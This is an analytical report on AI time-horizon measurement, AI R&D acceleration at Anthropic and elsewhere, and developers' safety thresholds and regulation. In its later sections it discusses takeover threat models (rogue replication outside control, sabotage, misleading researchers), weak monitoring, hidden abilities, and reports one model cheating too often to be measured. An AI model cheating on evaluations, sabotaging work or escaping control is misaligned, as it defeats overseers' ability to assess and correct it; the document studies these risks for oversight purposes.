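If every request was possible, OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October, which supports Naam's claim of slow progress. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about six months. A small share of impossible requests could therefore explain the apparent slowness. But impossible requests can't plausibly explain the whole gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's. Even if 30% of the requests were impossible, METR's horizons of about 40 hours at 50% and 8 hours at 80% would still be six or seven times as long as OpenAI's.

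The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% figures. All the success rates used in this calculation are below 50%, so the 80% horizon comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Results for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

An 80% success rate also isn't the right standard for every purpose. Lewis points out that for a goal like a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and greater reliability would be a bonus.

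#### Whose hours

Part of the remaining gap may come from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR measures how long newcomers to a project take, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, its 2.2-hour horizon would equal 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. The upper end matches METR's result.

This does not make the agents any more useful to OpenAI. Without an agent, the company would usually give the task to a researcher who knows the project, so the insider's time is the better guide to how much work the agent saves. METR's times may be more relevant to a company that would otherwise hire a contractor. Forecasters who use a horizon to make predictions about jobs should say whether they are comparing the agent with an insider or a contractor.

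### Like-for-like comparisons

The comparisons differ in how much they hold constant.

| Comparison | Models | Tasks | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench's tests and maintainers' review | Same | Same | Automatic tests against human judgment |
| OpenAI in March and in October | Newer in October | Different requests | Same |
| Naam's leading-model ratio | Different | Different | Different |
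| Naam's ratio for the same models | Same | Different | Different |
| OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% | Different | Delegated tasks against all research work | No intervention against supervised work |

The maintainers' review gives the clearest evidence that a test score can overstate how usable an agent's work is, because it is the only comparison that changes one thing at a time. But it is dated, since the newest model it covers came out in September 2025. OpenAI's comparison of March with October is the next-best evidence, and it could become a good measure of progress if the company also tested new models on old requests.

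METR's suite and a company's internal records currently differ in their tasks, how they count human time and who decides whether the agent succeeded. A fairer test would take a random sample of delegated tasks, including those the agent failed, and have both researchers who know the project and skilled newcomers attempt them. Their times would show how far OpenAI's hours differ from METR's, and the tasks nobody could finish would show how many requests were impossible. If the same reviewers then judged people's and agents' work without knowing whose it was, most of the remaining gap would reflect a real difference in ability.

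## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Evaluators worry that AI could speed up its own development, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which agents automate AI research and compress many years of progress into months. A long time horizon leads to that outcome only if nothing else holds the research back. An agent might finish a month-long programming project overnight, but its developer would still progress slowly if each experiment needed weeks on scarce chips or nobody could tell which experiments were worth running. METR and others have therefore begun to measure AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up the development of new ones.

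### Faster tasks, researchers and progress

A claim that AI makes researchers three times as fast could refer to how quickly they finish one task, how much they produce overall, or how quickly their company's models improve, and these can differ a great deal.

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, half of it spent writing code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI tool triples the speed of coding and does nothing for the rest. The project now takes

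20/3 + 20 ≈ 26.7 hours,

so the researcher completes projects 40/26.7 = 1.5 times as fast. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would leave the other 20 hours, and the researcher would be only twice as fast.

The gain is somewhat larger if researchers can replace some of their other work with code that is now quick to write, for example by running two quick experiments instead of spending an afternoon deciding between them. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula that allows for this, which gives 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 for the same example.

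Progress across the company also depends on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up ≈ (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, a researcher speed-up of 1.5 gives an overall speed-up of 1.5^0.55 ≈ 1.25.

| What speeds up | Factor in the example |
|---|---|
| One coding task | 3 |
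| Output per researcher | 1.5 |
| Overall pace of research | 1.25 |

The exponents in the last step are guesses, but as long as compute is limited, any plausible values would make the overall gain smaller than the researcher's.

### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much time AI saves on a task. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

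Those tools are long out of date. The trial also found that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. That finding is still relevant because many newer estimates of speed-up depend on what people say about their own work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

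| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

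Leaving a single task out of a trial can hide the whole effect of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial shows no speed-up.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so the times with and without AI were not for quite the same work.

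METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite that recent models have sped developers up, a view based partly on conversations with participants.

Every fix to the design has a drawback. METR could give all the developers the same fixed tasks so that nobody could withhold any, but the developers would no longer be working on their own projects. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but fewer people would agree to work for months without it. Shorter and better-paid trials may be the best option, though they would still measure only the time saved on tasks.

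### Surveys and lines of code

Surveys are cheaper, and researchers can use them to ask about the value of people's work as well as its speed. In METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), technical workers reported a median threefold speed-up but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because they spent some of the time they saved on less important work. They put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, when experienced developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The trial studied a different group, but the discrepancy is one reason to suspect that the survey answers are too high.

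According to Kwa, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, including when thinking and in meetings. Its author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and question framing.

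The amount of code engineers merge is a measure of AI's effect that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out how much of the eightfold increase could be real. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest version of the formula gives a researcher speed-up of

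8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The result stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If extra code is worth little, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made it extremely quick to write, which would free a lot of their time. If extra code is worth a lot, a smaller reduction in coding time would be enough. That would free less time, but the greater value of the extra code would nearly make up for it.

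The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Both assumptions are doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, output has really increased about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more conservative model then gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the code may also be barely useful. METR's staff use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another.

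Kwa's central guess is that coding agents alone speed up researchers by a factor of about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with his assumptions. Applying Greenblatt's formula to this guess gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the overall pace more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

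The records covered benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, employee surveys and use of AI. METR also saw forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model by when most of Anthropic's employees gained access to it, and found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

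The result depends on how METR analysed the data.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is much lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they are.

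METR's overall judgment also draws on non-public evidence. The judgment compares the pace in October 2026 with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not know how far the speed-up extends to messier work, and that its team had some internal disagreements. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

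#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, 80% of the increase would be 0.8, so AI R&D acceleration would be about 1.8. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which corresponds to AI R&D acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor.

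The employees METR interviewed said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen signs that this might come soon. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

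Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

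The AECI trend is public, although outsiders have to trust Anthropic's scores for unreleased models. But METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as is its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure or judge how likely the acceleration is to continue. A researcher's favoured explanation is also redacted from one interview, and readers learn only that it was something other than AI.

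Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. This may be true, because METR would have little reason to stress the unpublished evidence if it weakened its case. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another team with the same access might reach a different number.

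METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

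The assessment revealed that the estimated speed-up was closer to 2 than Anthropic's own publications had made clear. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

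### Other readings of the same data

METR's analysis treats October 2025 as the point where a straight line became steeper. dprkay suggests that a single jump explains part of the rise. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger and more capable family than the Opus models before them, so scores could have jumped with the move to the larger size. A line with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope fits the data quite well, and its new slope is only 1.63 times the old one. If the slope changes ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, the factor is 1.69.

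Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models rule out a jump in scores at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, which one can argue for using only the public models. METR's finding about training compute also counts against the idea that a larger model explains most of the rise, although dprkay wonders whether METR meant only that compute had not begun to grow faster.

dprkay's reading changes the estimate of the past more than that of the present. The fitted line for Mythos rises by 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's line by about 29. The speed-up looks smaller mainly because the earlier line is steeper. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. All these lines rest on a few models with wide error bars.

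Another objection is that coding agents may not have caused the break in Anthropic's scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index had a very similar break in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Their growth rate roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Nobody attributed that break to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, possibly because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning began to produce gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

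On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the field as a whole speeding up twice. That would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. Totals can mislead in the same way when a faster-growing company overtakes a slower one. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the change came from Anthropic's larger share of the combined revenue.

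Time horizons give this objection some support. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizons doubled about every 3.7 months. They then rose from 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, or 2.9 doublings at a rate of one every four months. If progress across the field had become twice as fast, they would have doubled in less than two months. The comparison is crude, because METR changed its task suite and did not measure horizons for Anthropic's unreleased models, but the measured growth is still hard to reconcile with progress becoming twice as fast at every leading developer.

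As with time horizons, equal steps on AECI may not represent equal gains in ability. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Developers build new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which could affect the shape of the line.

One year of data is too little to separate these explanations, but more would help. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve. If reinforcement learning sped up Anthropic's progress only once, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

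### What a doubling would imply

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speedup from METR's result. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and find better algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so the whole gain must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to provide between half and two thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

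Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when researchers work faster. Cotra therefore raises her rough estimate to 10. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

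Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. This is only weak evidence for the estimate, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The estimate also depends heavily on Cotra's assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, a researcher speed-up of only 3.5 would double the overall pace, partly because the formula leaves out the share of progress that comes from larger training runs.

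Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, warns that the speed-up could compound as models improve. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI is closer to automating AI research than he had thought, but he is less certain that the feedback would keep getting stronger after that.

The doubling is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. But Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later, and that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. If AI did not cause the acceleration, he argues, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which would also make rapid feedback somewhat more likely. Even without such feedback, he expects full automation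 to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

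## Using the results in deployment decisions

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to work out which abilities would be dangerous, how close the model is to them, and how fast the gap is closing. The table shows a complete example of this reasoning, with invented numbers.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Route to harm | Agents take over most of a company's AI research, and models improve faster than staff can check them |
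| Ability it requires | Finishing month-long research projects without help |
| Threshold | A 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks |
| Test | A task suite that gives reliable results well beyond 25 hours |
| Safety margin | Act at 25 hours instead of 160 |
| Action | Delay release and wider internal use until security and monitoring are stronger |

The margin is needed because evaluators may have under-elicited the model, and because models will improve before the next test. Suppose the true horizon could be *e* times the measured one, the next test is *m* months away, and horizons double every *d* months. The developer should then act at

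alarm level = threshold / (*e* × 2^(*m*/*d*)).

| Possible under-elicitation (*e*) | Months to next test (*m*) | Doubling time (*d*) | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 7 months | 44 h |
| 2 times | 6 | 3.6 months | 25 h |
| 2 times | 3 | 3.6 months | 45 h |
| 7 times | 6 | 3.6 months | 7 h |

Testing twice as often makes up for the faster growth. The last row uses the sevenfold gain that UK AISI got on cyber tasks by raising the token limit and shows how much of the margin poor elicitation can use up.

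The least certain step is estimating how long a time horizon a model would need to cause a given harm. OpenAI's internal horizon was about one-eighteenth of METR's figure, so a model with a 160-hour horizon on tests might manage only nine-hour tasks in a real company. But a model with a much shorter horizon might also cause harm if people divided the work into shorter tasks for it.

### The developers' thresholds

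The main developers describe their thresholds in voluntary frameworks. The table compares the thresholds for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (which took effect on 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation | High: every researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: AI research is fully automated, or a generation's progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Models could replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or their use has substantially sped up AI progress |
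| Evidence | All relevant evidence, with no fixed test | Automated tests with preset warning levels, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests with alert levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Security research, records of AI development, alignment assessments, external review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

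Because none of these thresholds is defined as a time horizon, measuring a model's horizon can help show that it is far below them but can't show that it has crossed one.

The speeds in the table also measure different things. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much help each researcher gets, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast models improve. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so "effective compute", the product of the two, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9²) in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher, at roughly five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months. Under Greenblatt's formula with constant compute, researchers would have to work about 19 times as fast to reach that pace.

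By autumn 2026, Google had not reached its automation or acceleration thresholds, according to the Gemini 4 Argon model card cited by FutureSearch. This fits with the very short horizons Naam calculated from the same card for work inside Google.

The frameworks differ more on autonomy. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompts further tests, because it no longer believed these abilities required stronger safeguards. The current policy instead covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research and does not require safeguards for it.

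### From fixed margins to arguments

Anthropic once had a numerical safety margin. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and new tests after at most a fourfold increase. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold from just below the alarm level before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for under-elicitation. The whole buffer would last about 10 months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, and about five months if it grew 81-fold.

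Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

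According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced this structure with separate lists of its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

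In a personal post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepts that outsiders could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. These conditions are hard to meet because they require strong evidence about competitors' models or safeguards. The policy also allows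 Anthropic to pause in other cases.

### Duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, a developer must explain how it judges whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

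The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign must define levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when future models will reach it. They must add a safety margin that allows for the limits of their tests, such as under-elicitation. In most cases they must use independent evaluators, and they must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

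GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the AI Act. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a time horizon at which a developer must stop. Both mainly require developers to set their own thresholds and explain how they apply them. At least in California, it is therefore easier to fine a developer for ignoring a vague threshold than for choosing it badly.

### METR's conclusion about GPT-5

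In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR based a safety conclusion largely on a time horizon. METR considered three routes to catastrophe. GPT-5 might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise set off very rapid progress. It might replicate outside human control, which would require it to get money, maintain servers and avoid being shut down. Or it might mislead researchers and sabotage their work in ways that made later disasters more likely.

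GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, seemed far too weak to speed up research tenfold or to carry out an escape. Either would involve weeks of work, and on METR's curve the model would fail about three quarters of eight-hour tasks. Even the top of the confidence interval for its horizon was about four and a half hours. METR had also found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

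The sabotage route depends less on the time horizon, because a model could mislead its evaluators within a short task. For this route, METR relied more on its reading of GPT-5's reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist. It concluded that all three routes were unlikely.

METR also considered models that OpenAI might build and use before the next evaluation. It later restated its conclusion that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through research automation or rogue replication. This mattered because a conclusion about GPT-5 alone would have been out of date as soon as OpenAI had a stronger model. But METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

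### How the margin shrank

A month-long horizon (160 working hours) is a convenient benchmark for estimating how much time such an argument leaves. The next table shows how long it would take to get from each model's measured horizon to that benchmark if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | Months to 160 hours | Months from the top of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 22 | 19 |
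| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 21 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 h | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported November 2026 | about 40 h | 7 | – |

The projected date for month-long horizons stays fairly stable, at around spring or summer 2027, but most of the time before that date has passed. The measurement for Opus 4.6 was so imprecise that the top of its interval was already 66 hours, which left much less of the remaining margin.

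METR still assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the way it had assessed GPT-5. According to METR, the evaluators checked whether the model was on the historical trend, extrapolated the trend, and compared the result with the abilities that each route to harm would require. They concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. This reasoning depends on progress staying close to the trend, so the evaluators also needed assurances that OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training in a way that made it more dangerous.

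METR found the developer's argument harder to accept for Opus 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating it.

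METR changed its mind because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. The absence of such reports is good evidence about a public model that many people have tried for months, but it would be weak evidence about a model that only its developer uses.

Later in 2026, the argument could no longer rely much on the time horizon. METR could not measure one reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied primarily on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR ran only a few tests itself, including Sunlight, a task in which the model conducts open-ended research and writes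 a report.

### The October 2026 review

By 2026, developers' safety arguments depended more on how models behaved and on the safeguards around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addressed the risk of sabotage by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across most situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes. It claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

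In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They thought the evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

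The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Even so, its result is uncomfortable, because limited capability was the most convincing part of the safety argument, and every new model weakens that part. If the next few doublings of the time horizon remove it, Anthropic will need much better evidence that its models won't try to cause harm, or that it would catch them if they did.

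### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the documents for Anthropic's share sale. In the first version, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold.

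Anthropic based the decision in the last statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, even without a model that can replace its researchers. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the statement, states that such a model is not close, and Anthropic did not think that Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

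Zinner sees good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them. If Anthropic waited until the scores showed a doubling, the faster research would already have been under way for months. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it removed such forecasts from METR's report.

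#### Whether it happened earlier

Cotra had argued on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, because the roughly twofold speed-up METR had just reported looked like the doubling the policy describes.

The answer depends on what one compares the current pace with. Anthropic requires a doubling relative to both the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without that help. Call the earlier pace 1 and the current pace 2. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, so the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The current pace is then

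2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times what Anthropic would expect without AI, which is short of a doubling. On the historical comparison alone, METR's central estimate just reaches the threshold.

Anthropic may not have intended this strict reading. Its policy includes a separate test of whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, which would hardly be necessary if Anthropic had already subtracted everything else. Cotra uses only the historical comparison when summarizing the policy. Either reading leaves room for disagreement, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3.

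The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a single lasting boost, as nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI suggests, this condition would not be met. METR's finding that no bottleneck would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year supports the opposite conclusion.

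METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered an even earlier date, 15 July. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These positions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, meant to be crossed while a developer still has time to prepare.

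#### What the policy requires now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic plans to take these steps:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Record all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- Assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining how they work internally, and test whether its own audits can catch problems.
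- Get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together.
- Report on this work, with review by at least one outside party.

Anthropic told investors that as AI does more of the research, people may no longer be able to follow or control some of the company's processes. The plan for complete records addresses this danger, but it also uses AI to check the records, so it depends partly on the models it is meant to monitor.

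Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed group could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. This level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state attackers. The developer should also guard against threats from its own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards on its own.

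It is also unclear whether the promise to delay applies. It applies only if Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Such evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week in METR's November results.

### When to test

A test just before release comes too late for some dangers. A model can speed up AI research, commit sabotage or be obtained by a spy while only the developer's staff are using it. The July threshold dispute concerned work inside Anthropic, which delaying a public release would not have slowed much.

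Testing checkpoints during training gives developers the earliest warning. A low score on a checkpoint is weak reassurance, however, because later training or a better scaffold can add abilities. The final version also needs testing, preferably before staff give it sensitive access.

Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, as its August risk report describes. It must also publish an analysis if it concludes that an internal model's risks from sabotage or research automation significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The analysis is due within 30 days of that conclusion, regardless of when employees first used the model.

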